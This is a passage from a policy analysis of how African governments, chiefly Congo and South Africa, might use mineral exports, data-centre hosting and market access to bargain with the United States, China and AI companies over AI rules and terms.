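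In October China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. It also said it would examine applications case by case when the material was for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, while the United States halved a 20% tariff and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

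New America argues that this truce weakened Congo's position two weeks after the quotas began, because the United States has less reason to invest in African supply if it can get minerals through a deal with China. That seems right for rare earths and gallium, which the truce covered directly. It applies less clearly to cobalt, because Congo is still the main source and American interest in its mines continued.

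China had more power than Congo mainly because it controls the later stages of production. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. Carmakers need magnets, so a new mine in Australia or California is of little use to them until somebody also builds a refinery and a magnet factory, which takes years. The largest American rare-earth mine long sent most of its output to China for processing. Congo, by contrast, has the mines but exports its cobalt for others to refine.

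Refining also lets a government choose which customers to hurt. Chinese officials can ask who will use a magnet and for what, then approve one customer and refuse another. Congolese officials see only truckloads of cobalt hydroxide powder, and their export records may not show its final destination. Shanghai Metals Market found that South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia accounted for nearly a third of the hydroxide in those records, by weight, for the first half of 2026, though most of it was probably only passing through. ARECOMS could not withhold cobalt from a particular AI company, because it doesn't know which cobalt that company will eventually use.

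Congo's government banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates by a decree of 29 June 2026 to encourage local processing, according to ABC Color's *La RDC activa la suspensión de exportaciones de cobalto* (2026). Indonesia banned nickel ore exports in 2020, and refineries followed quickly, largely with Chinese money. New America reports that Zimbabwe's restrictions on raw lithium drew more than $1bn of Chinese investment in processing, but that Congo's unreliable electricity, poor transport and unclear tax rules discourage investors. If refineries are built in Congo, Chinese firms will probably own many of them. Congo would then export a more valuable product and know more about who buys it. That could give it more bargaining power with carmakers and perhaps with Washington, but data centres and chip factories would still need very little cobalt.

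## The US-Congo minerals partnership and Pax Silica

Congo's cobalt quotas restrict supply to all buyers, but in 2025 the country also sought a deal with one of them. M23 had captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo, in January, and CSIS's *Building Critical Minerals Cooperation* reports that President Félix Tshisekedi offered the United States access to Congolese minerals in exchange for military help. The two governments signed a Strategic Partnership Agreement in Washington on 4 December, the same day that Tshisekedi and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, met there to confirm a peace deal. Congo thus attempted linkage, trading minerals for security, and the result shows what a mineral producer can get from the government that has most power over frontier AI developers.

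### What Congo gave

Under the *Strategic Partnership Agreement* between the United States and the Democratic Republic of Congo, Congo must draw up a list of mineral assets and unlicensed exploration areas called the Strategic Asset Reserve. American investors get a right of first offer on projects in the reserve. They have three months to submit a proposal after Congo announces a project, and those who submit one get three months to negotiate, renewable once. Other investors, including Congolese ones, may have to wait nine months for a second round. Companies that are at least one-third owned by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean shareholders don't qualify for either round.

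Under the right of first offer, Congo has to consider American bids first, but it can turn them down, and it makes the final choice among the eligible bidders. However, every successful bidder must show how the project would help supply the US market.

Congo also promised tax and regulatory incentives for "qualifying strategic projects", which can include existing mines. A project can qualify if Americans hold a majority of it, or if American and other approved investors together own 40% and either control its board or have guaranteed rights to its output. Everyone else may own at most 40%, a ceiling that falls in steps to 10% after twenty years. Public Citizen's *Critical Minerals and Contested Sovereignty* (2026), a critical memo to the US Congress by four advocacy groups, overstates the rule by saying that Americans must hold a majority.

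The partnership gives American and other approved buyers the first offer on minerals for export from reserve and qualifying projects, on normal commercial terms, provided the minerals go to the US market. Congo also intends to send more of its metal west by rail to the Angolan port of Lobito. Within five years, it aims to use that route for 50% of the copper and 30% of the cobalt that the state and its companies sell from their shares in joint ventures. These targets don't cover what CMOC or Glencore sells for itself.

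The most far-reaching commitment is Congo's promise to amend a 2014 tax and customs law and make any other "legislative and constitutional reforms" needed to bring its law into line with the agreement. It had twelve months, until 4 December 2026, to do so. The reforms include freezing investors' tax terms for a renewable ten-year period and refunding their value-added tax within 90 days. The United States thus obtained changes in Congolese law as a buyer of minerals, whereas Hlophe wants the countries that sell minerals to obtain better rules from the buyers.

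Congo kept control of its export limits. The agreement recognises its sovereign right to set export policy, and ARECOMS must notify Washington of any change to the cobalt quotas, but only for consultation. The government also intends to brief the US ambassador every quarter. ARECOMS stopped cobalt exports again in November 2026, almost a year after the agreement took effect. Friends of the Congo's *US–Congo strategic minerals deal* reports that Jean-Marie Kalonji, an activist challenging the agreement in court, claimed at a press conference in April 2026 that Congo could no longer decide on its strategic minerals alone, which is wrong about quotas. The duty to notify could still weaken a future threat to restrict exports by giving buyers time to stockpile.

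Kalonji's complaint is stronger for new mines. A Joint Steering Committee of five American and five Congolese officials oversees the agreement and decides by consensus. If the two sides disagree about whether a bidder is eligible, Congo can't sign a contract until the committee resolves the dispute.

### What Congo got in return

Tshisekedi wanted security most, but the agreement only commits the two governments to "explore" a security memorandum. They did agree on one, since a February 2026 State Department statement on allAfrica refers to a memorandum of 4 December on an expanded security partnership. The memorandum did not quickly end the fighting. M23 briefly entered the town of Uvira in December, and in late January 2026 the rebels still held the areas containing most of eastern Congo's key minerals, according to The Straits Times' *Rebel leader denounces US-DRC minerals deal one year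 after Goma's fall*. The war might have gone worse without American mediation, but nobody can measure that.

The agreement rules out any obligation on either government to spend money, and Washington only "intends" to help raise finance for mines, railways and power. Public Citizen contrasts this wording with the many things Congo "shall" do. Most of the firm duties are Congolese, although Congo also only "intends" to meet the rail targets. The US development lender followed up with letters of interest, not loans, for mining and infrastructure investments of about a billion dollars each.

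The agreement has no provisions on AI, chips or computing. The closest are a general clause on scientific and technological cooperation and another that lets Congo nominate "technology systems" among its own priority projects. Congo could therefore propose a data centre and ask for help with the financing. The two governments can add to the steering committee's functions by written agreement, so the committee could even discuss AI rules. One of its American members comes from the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules for chips. But the Congolese members come from the ministries of foreign affairs, economy, finance and planning and from the president's office. None of these works mainly on AI, so it isn't obvious who would raise the subject.

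Nash's bargaining theory helps explain the lopsided terms. Suppose two parties are again dividing $100m, but the first would lose $40m if talks failed, while the second would lose nothing. Nash's solution gives each the same gain over having no deal, so the first gets $30m and the second $70m. Congo was in the first party's position because it was losing a war, while the United States wanted Congolese minerals but could wait for them.

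If Congo had been at peace, it might have got better terms and been able to ask for something less urgent than security, such as help testing AI models in Congolese languages. The agreement is poor evidence that Washington would refuse such a request, since nothing in it suggests that Congo made one.

### The first year

Congo could offer only assets that others had not already taken. BNN Bloomberg's *Congo offers manganese, copper-cobalt and lithium assets to US investors* (2026) reports that its January 2026 shortlist included manganese at Kisenge, the Mutoshi copper-cobalt project, lithium licences, gold permits and coltan assets. The shortlist also included a venture that processes germanium, a metal used in fibre-optic cables and therefore more relevant to data centres than cobalt is. The steering committee had the first list of reserve assets before it at its inaugural meeting on 5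 February, according to allAfrica's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the Joint Steering Committee*.

China's position hardly changed. It controls about 80% of Congo's copper and cobalt mines, and the Congolese government wasn't challenging the Chinese contracts, according to a February interview by the French broadcaster RFI, republished by allAfrica. The interviewee added that the United States had no mining companies in Congo and had to work through joint ventures.

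The largest of these concerns Glencore's two big copper and cobalt operations. Orion, an American-backed investment consortium, planned to take a 40% stake in them, according to Common Dreams' *As US Firms Secure Deals for Congo's Minerals, Its Citizens Fight Back*. The transaction was worth $9bn and in its final stages in February, according to allAfrica's *Copper and Cobalt From Congo Soon in American Hands*, a report from the Catholic news agency Fides. Fides overstates the change by describing it as American control, since others would keep a majority stake. The mines already had a Western owner, so the sale would give American buyers access to more metal without taking any from a Chinese company. Congo's government would be neither the buyer nor the principal seller.

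The US development lender was also planning to buy a stake in a venture that sells Congolese minerals. Miridzhanian and Jones (2025) reported in *US Follows up on Congo-Rwanda Peace Deal with Plan to Secure Minerals* that this could give American users first refusal on copper and cobalt. It may be the quickest route to supplies, because a trading company can redirect metal from existing mines, whereas a new mine takes years to build.

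On 21 January, a group of lawyers challenged the agreement in Congo's Constitutional Court. They relied on Article 214 of the constitution, which requires parliament to approve several kinds of treaty, including those that change the country's laws. The government had put the agreement into force by signature alone. Tshisekedi's office replied that the partnership fell within the powers of the president and government. The economy minister, Daniel Mukoko Samba, said that parliament would consider it in March and that the government's majority would secure its approval. The plaintiffs were still fighting the agreement in late April.

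The promise of constitutional reform became more sensitive in July, when the same court cleared a referendum law that could open the way to a third term for Tshisekedi (The Brussels Times, *Congo's Constitutional Court clears the way for Tshisekedi third term*). His second and last permitted term ends in 2028. Neema (2026), in *Will the U.S.-DRC Strategic Partnership Agreement Endanger U.S. Interests in the DRC?*, argues that Tshisekedi is implicating Washington in this effort and that American silence could hurt the United States in the long run. The agreement's reforms concern investment, not presidential terms, but a president who wants a new constitution could use a treaty that calls for constitutional changes and a powerful partner that doesn't object. Some of the gains from mineral leverage may therefore go to the leader who signs the agreement rather than to the country.

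The agreement also faces opposition in Washington. On 17 August, 54 members of Congress wrote to four senior officials to question it and similar arrangements with other countries, according to allAfrica's *Congress Members 'Alarmed' By U.S.-DR Congo Mineral Deal* (2026). They warned of harm to human rights, the environment, local development and congressional oversight. Either side must give five years' notice to end the agreement. The notice period protects Congo if a new American president loses interest, but it also binds a future Congolese government that wants better terms.

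### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica links minerals and AI. Its members have signed two documents, and many more countries have signed the second than the first.

The founding text is the *Pax Silica Declaration*, published by the Government of Lithuania among others. Signatories encourage partnerships across the whole AI supply chain, including frontier foundation models, chips, data centres, energy and minerals refining. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no deadlines, quantities or penalties, and does not provide for safety tests. Its list of supply-chain stages includes minerals refining and processing but not mining, which is awkward for Congo because it mines cobalt and leaves most of the refining to China.

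The second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (in the version from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), deals more directly with rules. Signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. They also plan to cooperate on minerals, energy and chips, explore exporting AI systems together, and work towards wider access to computing power.

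| | Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Secure supply chains for AI | Light regulation, investment and wider use of AI |
| Signatories | 7 in December 2025, 25 by August 2026 | 35 in June 2026, 54 by 1 October |
| African participation | No African state among the members listed in June 2026 | Morocco and Mauritius joined in September 2026 |
| Promise on advanced technology | To endeavour to give trusted partners access | To work towards wider access to computing power |

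ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the founders as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and also gives the August totals. The June membership list, from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), includes India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Argentina, so membership isn't confined to rich Western allies.

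Members' gains depend largely on what else they negotiate. India signed the declaration in February 2026 together with a bilateral statement that covers cooperation on access to computing power and advanced processors, according to WAM's *India joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The statement only promises cooperation, but it puts India's request in writing, whereas Congo's agreement includes no request about AI. The Emirates have gone further and proposed a system for tracking American AI chips, according to the newsletter Middle East AI News. Such a proposal could influence how Washington controls exports. The Emirates can make it with some authority because they have money and large data centres, and because American officials worry about where chips sent to the Gulf end up.

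Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he still regards it as well placed to coordinate its members. Because it imposes no binding duties, joining commits a government to little, but the government also can't count on receiving chips in return.

Morocco's endorsement of the AI Opportunity Statement in September 2026 was less significant than the headlines suggested. The State Department announced on 1 October that 19 more countries, including Morocco and Mauritius, had endorsed the statement during the UN's high-level week, and celebrated that they had "aligned with the American tech stack". *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry* (Faouzi, 2026) described signatories as committing to align their "super intelligence supply chains" with those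 of the United States and Pax Silica economies. The statement contains no such commitment. Morocco did not promise to buy American technology or to refuse Chinese technology, and nobody promised it chips. Endorsing the statement is also not the same as signing the Pax Silica declaration.

Morocco did accept a position on regulation that Washington already held, so the influence over rules ran from Washington to Rabat. The statement wouldn't legally prevent Morocco from requiring safety tests before a foreign model enters its market. But American officials could object that such a requirement contradicts the light regulation Morocco endorsed, and Morocco would have received very little in return for giving them that argument.

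Kenya may be the next African candidate, though for now this is a think tank's proposal. A Carnegie Endowment briefing recommends a US-Kenya technology agreement that could lead to Kenyan membership of Pax Silica. It notes that the Emirates, already a member, are investing in African AI, and that the Emirati company G42 is investing in Kenya alongside Microsoft.

### Why producers bargain alone

African governments have agreed in principle to do better than this together. In 2025 the AU adopted Africa's Green Minerals Strategy, which urges members to process more of their minerals at home and build regional industries, especially for batteries and electric vehicles, instead of exporting ore. Countries would need to coordinate to build these industries, since few have all the necessary metals, electricity and customers. But the strategy has no penalty for a member that makes its own deal,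 and its goals are factories and jobs rather than AI rules.

Buyers and sellers were organised differently at the Critical Minerals Ministerial in Washington on 4 February 2026. According to RFI, 54 countries took part, and Congo was one of seven African delegations. Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc with minimum prices for critical minerals, so that cheap Chinese supply could not ruin other producers. Two days earlier, President Trump had launched a US minerals reserve backed by $10bn from the US Export-Import Bank, as Mongabay's *Scrutiny grows over DRC-US minerals deal* (2026) reports. The United States was building up stocks and trying to organise the market, and both strengthen a buyer. The African governments came separately. Guinea and Morocco signed bilateral minerals frameworks, and Congo discussed local processing and the railway to Lobito.

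A simple game shows why governments that favour negotiating together might still sign separate deals. Suppose two countries mine the same metal, and each can either hold out for a joint deal or sign its own now. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are invented.

| | Neighbour holds out | Neighbour signs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold out** | You get 80, neighbour gets 80 | You get 20, neighbour gets 100 |
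| **You sign alone** | You get 100, neighbour gets 20 | You get 50, neighbour gets 50 |

Signing earns a country 100 instead of 80 if its neighbour holds out, and 50 instead of 20 if its neighbour signs. Both countries therefore sign and get 50 each, although each would have got 80 if both had held out. They could avoid this outcome if they trusted each other, expected to bargain together many times, or could punish a country that broke ranks by signing.

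Congo has been in a producers' group before. In 1967 Chile, Peru, Zambia and Congo (later Zaire) founded CIPEC, a council of copper exporters. Its members agreed to cut exports by 10% in 1974 and then by 15%, but demand was weak, other countries kept producing, and the price stayed low. The members had a large share of copper exports but could not raise the price without control over rival supply. The group dissolved in 1988.

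The game fits cobalt less well, because Congo has few African competitors to fear. Congo wanted Washington to use its influence over Rwanda, and a bloc of African mineral producers would have had no comparable influence. The bloc might also have included Rwanda, whose troops UN experts accused of directing M23. Congo was unlikely to bargain jointly with a neighbour it accuses of occupying its mines. S&P Global notes that Rwanda signed its own framework with Washington, covering mining and mineral processing, alongside the Congolese agreement.

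African producers also sell different minerals. Guinea exports bauxite, Zimbabwe lithium and South Africa platinum, and a minimum price for one of these does not help a country that mines another. A broad coalition could agree on common terms, such as local processing or a share of investment set aside for training, but it would have to reconcile ministers with different customers and deadlines.

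Supporters of bilateral deals can fairly argue that they are faster. The Congo agreement took effect the day it was signed, and the steering committee met two months later. Congo was at war, and negotiating a common position among 55 governments would have taken longer. The agreement may also improve Congo's outside option by bringing in American buyers and investors to compete with Chinese ones. Its terms leave Congo free to form partnerships with other countries and regional organisations, including on mineral supply chains, so Congo could still join an African producers' group.

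The critics are right that Congo gave firm commitments in return for rather vague ones. They are also right about accountability, since a treaty that requires changes in national law should have gone to parliament before it took effect. But some of their objections would apply to a collective deal too, since an AU agreement could favour foreign investors, neglect miners and their neighbours, or leave out AI altogether.

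Without forming a cartel, African governments could agree on one modest clause, such as American help with safety tests in African languages, and each ask for it in its own minerals deal. No country would have to give up revenue or delay signing, so each would have little reason to defect. The United States and the AU launched a joint investment working group in January 2026, according to Railways Africa's *Joint Statement of the United States and African Union*, and African governments could use it to agree on the clause. But the group deals mainly with infrastructure, and the governments would first have to decide that the clause was worth asking for.

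## South Africa's platinum and its terms for data centres

South Africa has mines, as Congo does, but foreign companies also want to build data centres there and sell AI services to its government. The state could set conditions on all three. Nathan-Ross Adams, a South African researcher in AI law, argues in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (2026) that this gives the country more leverage over AI than any other in Africa. He published this on 23 April, while the government was taking comments on a draft national AI policy that he thought wasted the opportunity.

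His case has three premises. South Africa holds about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which he calls critical inputs to parts of the chip and data-centre supply chains. It also has Africa's largest data-centre market, worth $2.16bn in 2024 by one estimate. American and Chinese companies are competing there to supply the computing that African governments will depend on.

In return for access, Adams wants the government to set minimum terms for every foreign investment in computing above 500 million rand (about $30m). These would cover control of South African data and the transfer of technology. Operators would also have to report large concentrations of computing power, and a national AI safety institute would monitor how AI capabilities build up in the country. Adams also recommends four duties for cloud companies, taken from *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper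 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The companies would protect model weights from theft, keep records of how customers use their machines, check that customers follow safety standards, and cut off those that don't. A ministry could write these duties into a contract, unlike Hlophe's "international AI safety standards", which she left undefined.

### How much platinum AI uses

Reserves are a poor measure of leverage because nobody has mined the metal yet. The US Geological Survey put South Africa's share of world reserves at about 78% in 2025, after raising its estimate for Russia, but the revision didn't change how much metal either country could withhold. Annual output is a better measure. The shares below are approximate.

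| Metal | South Africa's share of world mining | Main uses | Use in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 70% | Catalytic converters, jewellery | Magnetic layer of hard disks |
| Palladium | Almost 40%, about level with Russia | Catalytic converters | Capacitors and plating |
| Rhodium | More than 80% | Catalytic converters | Very little |
| Iridium | More than 80% | Chemical plants, spark plugs | Crucibles for growing crystals used in components |
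| Ruthenium | About 90% | Electronics, chemicals | Hard disks and resistors |

South Africa has firmer control over these metals than Congo has over cobalt. Its trade minister can require permits for exports, and the government used that power in 2022 to ban exports of scrap metal. The mining companies refine most of their metal inside the country, along with much of the output of Zimbabwe, the only other large African producer. Zimbabwe therefore could not easily make up the shortfall if South Africa stopped selling.

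Platinum is hard to use as leverage over the AI industry because the industry buys so little of it. All electrical uses, including hard disks, account for about 100,000 of the roughly 8 million ounces the world uses each year. Recycling, mostly of old catalytic converters, supplies around fifteen times as much as those uses consume. An export ban would hurt car makers most, since they are by far the largest customers.

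South Africa earns roughly $10bn a year from platinum-group metals, or more than $800m a month. Suppose it banned exports and the price of platinum rose by $2,000 an ounce. Even if AI companies paid the whole increase on all platinum for electrical uses worldwide, it would cost them about $17m a month. South Africa would lose almost fifty times as much, a worse ratio than for Congolese cobalt, and would put more than 150,000 mining jobs at risk.

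Ruthenium gives South Africa a better chance. Disk makers use thin layers of it to fit more data on a disk, and data centres buy a large share of the world's high-capacity disks. Because ruthenium is a by-product of platinum mining, the government could withhold it and keep selling everything else. At an illustrative price of $1,000 an ounce, South Africa's output of perhaps 900,000 ounces a year would be worth $75m a month, less than a tenth of what a full ban would cost.

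But ruthenium is easy to stockpile. Electronics companies need roughly 10 to 15 tonnes a year, which would fit in a solid block of about one cubic metre. They have also coped with a shortage before. When disk makers adopted a new recording method in 2006, the price rose from around $100 an ounce to more than $800 in little over a year. They responded by recovering ruthenium from their manufacturing waste and using less of it on each disk, and by 2009 the price had fallen back to around $100. A threat to withhold ruthenium might win a small concession from a company with low stocks, but it probably wouldn't work a second time.

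### South Africa's share of the world's data centres

By most industry estimates, South Africa has at least half of Africa's data-centre capacity, which is probably about 0.5% of the world total. Having the most capacity in Africa gives it influence over companies that want African customers, but much less over frontier developers, which train their models and earn most of their money elsewhere.

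Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand ($300m) on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa by the end of 2027, on top of an earlier 20.4 billion rand. The company said it would spend about $80bn on AI data centres worldwide in its 2025 financial year, so losing the South African project would hardly affect its ability to build or run frontier models.

Whether investors could build elsewhere depends on what the data centre is for. A developer can train a model wherever it finds chips and cheap, reliable electricity, because no user is waiting for a response. South African banks and hospitals, however, want fast responses and often want their data kept in the country. A round trip to a server in Europe takes roughly a seventh of a second, which is fine for a chatbot but annoying in software that makes many requests in a row. *AI Nationalisms Chapter 6* (AI Now Institute, 2024) describes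 how American companies also use their South African subsidiaries to supply other African countries. These companies would therefore accept some conditions to stay in the market, but they could easily build a training centre on another continent.

Adams worries that the country has little time, because governments can renegotiate very little once the infrastructure is in place. The economist Raymond Vernon's theory of foreign investment predicts the opposite. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he argued that a company has most power before it invests, and that the host government gains power afterwards because the company can't take a mine or an oil well home. Data centres only partly fit this theory. The building stays, but the chips inside lose much of their value within about five years, and a company that dislikes new conditions can choose not to replace them. Its customers have also built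 their systems around its software and would find it expensive to leave. Adams is probably right that it's better to set terms early.

The state could attach its terms to approvals that data centres already need. An investor writing in TechCentral describes having to obtain grid connections, municipal supply agreements, environmental approvals and water-use licences at the same time. The government could speed up some of these approvals for companies that accept its terms, though it would probably need new legislation to refuse an approval on grounds of AI safety. Investors might resist another requirement because they already face so many.

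South Africa has had mixed results with such conditions. Its black economic empowerment rules encourage companies to share ownership with people whom apartheid excluded. Multinationals that don't want to sell shares can instead fund local suppliers and training, as Microsoft and Amazon have done. Telecommunications licences had a stricter requirement of 30% local ownership by disadvantaged groups, which Elon Musk's satellite internet service Starlink refused to accept. In December 2025 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, directed the regulator to recognise the investment alternative for these licences too, and denied that he had designed the change for Starlink. Foreign technology companies accept development spending as a condition of entry, but a company that can do without the South African market may wait for the rule to change.

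### What compute reporting would find

Compute reporting is the demand most closely connected with frontier AI, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough sign of its capabilities. Adams doesn't propose a reporting threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and that threshold shows what a South African rule could detect.

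An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. A developer with 90 days, or $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 3{,}200 \text{ chips}$$

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $100m, more than three times Adams's investment threshold, and the site would draw about 5 megawatts. South Africa could host a site of this size. Cassava Technologies, a company that builds digital infrastructure across Africa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips there. With a reporting rule, the government could therefore detect somebody training a fairly powerful model in the country, and would know who was using the country's largest clusters.

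Developers now use well over ten times as much computation to train frontier models, on sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, and South Africa hosts none of this training. Reporting would give the government information about its own territory, which a safety institute could share with counterparts abroad. The government would not learn anything from it about a model trained in Texas, even if South Africans used that model every day.

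### Huawei and DeepSeek against Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Adams's strongest premise is the rivalry between suppliers. He recounts a Bloomberg report that Harrison Li, a Huawei cloud executive for sub-Saharan Africa, offered technology managers a package of Huawei computing and language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The package was reportedly more than 90% cheaper than alternatives in some cases. Huawei has three data centres in South Africa and helped build the country's fibre network. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle all have cloud regions there.

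Chinese suppliers are also gaining users elsewhere in Africa. Ninsiima Melissa (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, reports that Chinese open-weight models are increasingly popular with developers in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria, who find it easier to adapt an existing model than to build one. China is also the largest financier of infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa, so a government that buys Chinese computing may already owe money to Chinese lenders. This debt can weaken its bargaining position when it negotiates with a Chinese supplier.

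Competition between suppliers can get a buyer a lower price or better conditions. In an invented example, a government department would pay up to $100m for five years of AI services, which would cost Microsoft $60m to provide and Huawei $50m. If only Microsoft bids, it can charge close to $100m. If Huawei also bids, it can win at just under $60m, saving the department about $40m. The department could instead fix the price at $80m and choose the supplier that offers the best conditions. Microsoft could then spend up to $20m on local data storage, outside audits or tests in isiZulu and still cover its costs.

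For this to work, both suppliers have to believe the department might choose the other. The US Commerce Department tried to make Huawei a riskier choice in May 2025 by warning that using its Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. But a buyer that likes DeepSeek doesn't have to buy from Huawei. Microsoft added a DeepSeek model to its own cloud in January 2025, and South African institutions can download the weights and run them themselves.

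Adams prefers running open models on local machines under South African data rules. He thinks that Huawei's package could expose data to Chinese authorities, and that closed American models leave customers dependent on developers who can change prices and access as they like. A commentary in ITWeb similarly argues for domestic control over the riskiest public-sector uses, citing local expertise at the language-technology company Lelapa AI and at universities in Johannesburg, Cape Town and Pretoria. Even a modest local service would give the government a better alternative if talks with foreign suppliers failed.

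None of this gives South Africa a say in how frontier models are developed. A supplier can give one customer a discount, or store its data in Johannesburg, without changing anything for the others, but decisions about training and release affect every customer. If a developer delayed a model for a month to run more safety tests, it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and a $20m South African contract would not persuade it to accept that loss. The cloud company may not make the decision anyway, since Microsoft, for example, sells models that OpenAI and others develop.

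Contracts can still improve South Africa's position. iAfrica's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, an opinion piece from 1 December 2026, notes that private contracts already settle many questions about AI in the country, often on terms written for a foreign market. If the state bought AI as a single customer, it could insist on seeing safety test results and on further tests in local languages. If a developer found a serious weakness when its model was used in isiZulu, it might then fix the model for everyone. South Africa would then have real influence over a frontier model, but only on a narrow point and only as long as the fix was cheap for the developer.

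### The draft AI policy and its withdrawal

Three days after Adams's article appeared, Malatsi withdrew the draft policy that Adams wanted to strengthen. Cabinet had approved the draft for comment, and the government had published it on 10 April. News24 then discovered that several academic journals in its references did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a government gazette notice made it formal on the 12th.

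The draft was closer to Adams's position than his criticism suggests. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed a national AI safety institute, although the institute would advance safety research and write guidelines rather than monitor capabilities. The department wanted to protect data sovereignty in public procurement and reduce the country's dependence on American and Chinese hardware. It also recognised that some highly capable foundation models present unpredictable risks and need their own regulatory thresholds, which is more than most African governments have said about frontier AI.

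Adams is right, though, that the department did not treat these aims as something to bargain for. It proposed favourable energy terms for local data centres without saying what operators should give in return. It mentioned critical minerals only as a resource whose long-term supply the country should secure. Much of the wording was deliberately open-ended, and the department described the draft as a starting point.

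The team redrafting South Africa's AI policy had until 30 November to give it to the minister, and the department hopes to take it to Cabinet by March 2027, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports. The public will see the new draft only after Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Parliament's communications committee expected a briefing on 17 November, but the official who came said she had no mandate to lead the delegation, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. At the same meeting, committee researcher Khanyisani Xulu proposed a dedicated AI Act under which high-impact systems would have to show how they reached their outputs. MPs doubted whether anyone could audit complex systems that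 closely.

The safety institute may not survive. It was one of seven new bodies in the withdrawn draft, and Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the government's expert panel, said the department itself recognised that creating all seven was not very feasible (interview summarised in Head Topics, *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*). The panel preferred to give new tasks to existing bodies and create new ones only where there was a gap. This needn't be a defeat for Adams, because an existing research council could test models well if it had the money and staff.

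The delay weakens South Africa's leverage more than the choice of institution does. Because a policy is not a law, binding minimum terms would need legislation or new licence conditions after the comment period. Microsoft will probably have spent most of its $300m by then.

### Relations with Washington

South Africa also bargains under pressure from the government that could regulate American developers. In 2025 the Trump administration cut aid, expelled the South African ambassador and, in August, imposed a 30% tariff on most of the country's goods. It objected to South Africa's land law and its genocide case against Israel, among other things. The tariff exempted platinum-group metals, which suggests that American officials valued the supply. This leverage was limited, however, and did not protect the country's cars or citrus fruit from tariffs.

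The dispute with the United States has made it harder for South Africa to seek an exchange of minerals for AI rules through the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025 and put both subjects on the agenda. The leaders' declaration in Johannesburg that November endorsed a voluntary framework on critical minerals and an initiative to support AI in Africa. The summit was a good opportunity to link the two, but the United States boycotted it. Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20, which the United States chairs, and American officials left it out of the first preparatory meeting. South Africa lost a regular seat beside the governments that matter most for frontier AI, in a year when the American agenda included new technologies.

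The dispute also makes it harder for South Africa to play American suppliers against Chinese ones. Bad relations make a threat to move to Huawei more believable, but South Africa would also have to convince Washington that it would stay with American suppliers if it got what it wanted. It belongs to BRICS and helped found China's AI organisation, so US officials may assume that it will move closer to China whatever they offer. They would then have more reason to punish South Africa than to concede. American companies are easier to bargain with than the US government because they want the business, but they need US export licences to ship advanced chips.

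President Cyril Ramaphosa approached the companies directly in November 2026, when he led a week-long delegation to Silicon Valley. Malatsi went too, hoping to build partnerships while his department rewrote the policy, according to The Citizen's *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*. At the end of the trip, Ramaphosa promised to produce a national AI action plan within 90 days. The plan is meant to attract infrastructure investment and give universities, researchers and startups access to frontier models, iAfrica's *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* reports. Ramaphosa also wants South Africa to use its renewable energy to export computing services. The United States has complicated this by threatening a data-centre tax, though it has given no details.

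The government is making these requests because it wants companies to come, and it would find it awkward to threaten them at the same time. Still, Ramaphosa wrote in his newsletter on 23 November that advanced AI needs "effective safeguards, independent evaluation and appropriate governance". He is due to outline the action plan in February, before Cabinet has considered the new AI policy, and he could use the plan to make evaluation part of the terms on which South Africa buys models and hosts data centres.

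## Nigeria's penalties against Meta and the value of African markets

While South Africa hoped to set terms before foreign companies invested, Nigeria penalised a company that already had tens of millions of users there. Between July 2024 and February 2025, three Nigerian regulators demanded $290.3m in total from Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta warned that it might shut down two of these services in the country. Although the disputes were about privacy, consumer rights and advertising rather than AI, they still test whether market access gives a state bargaining power, because either side could end a relationship that both valued.

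### Three regulators, three cases

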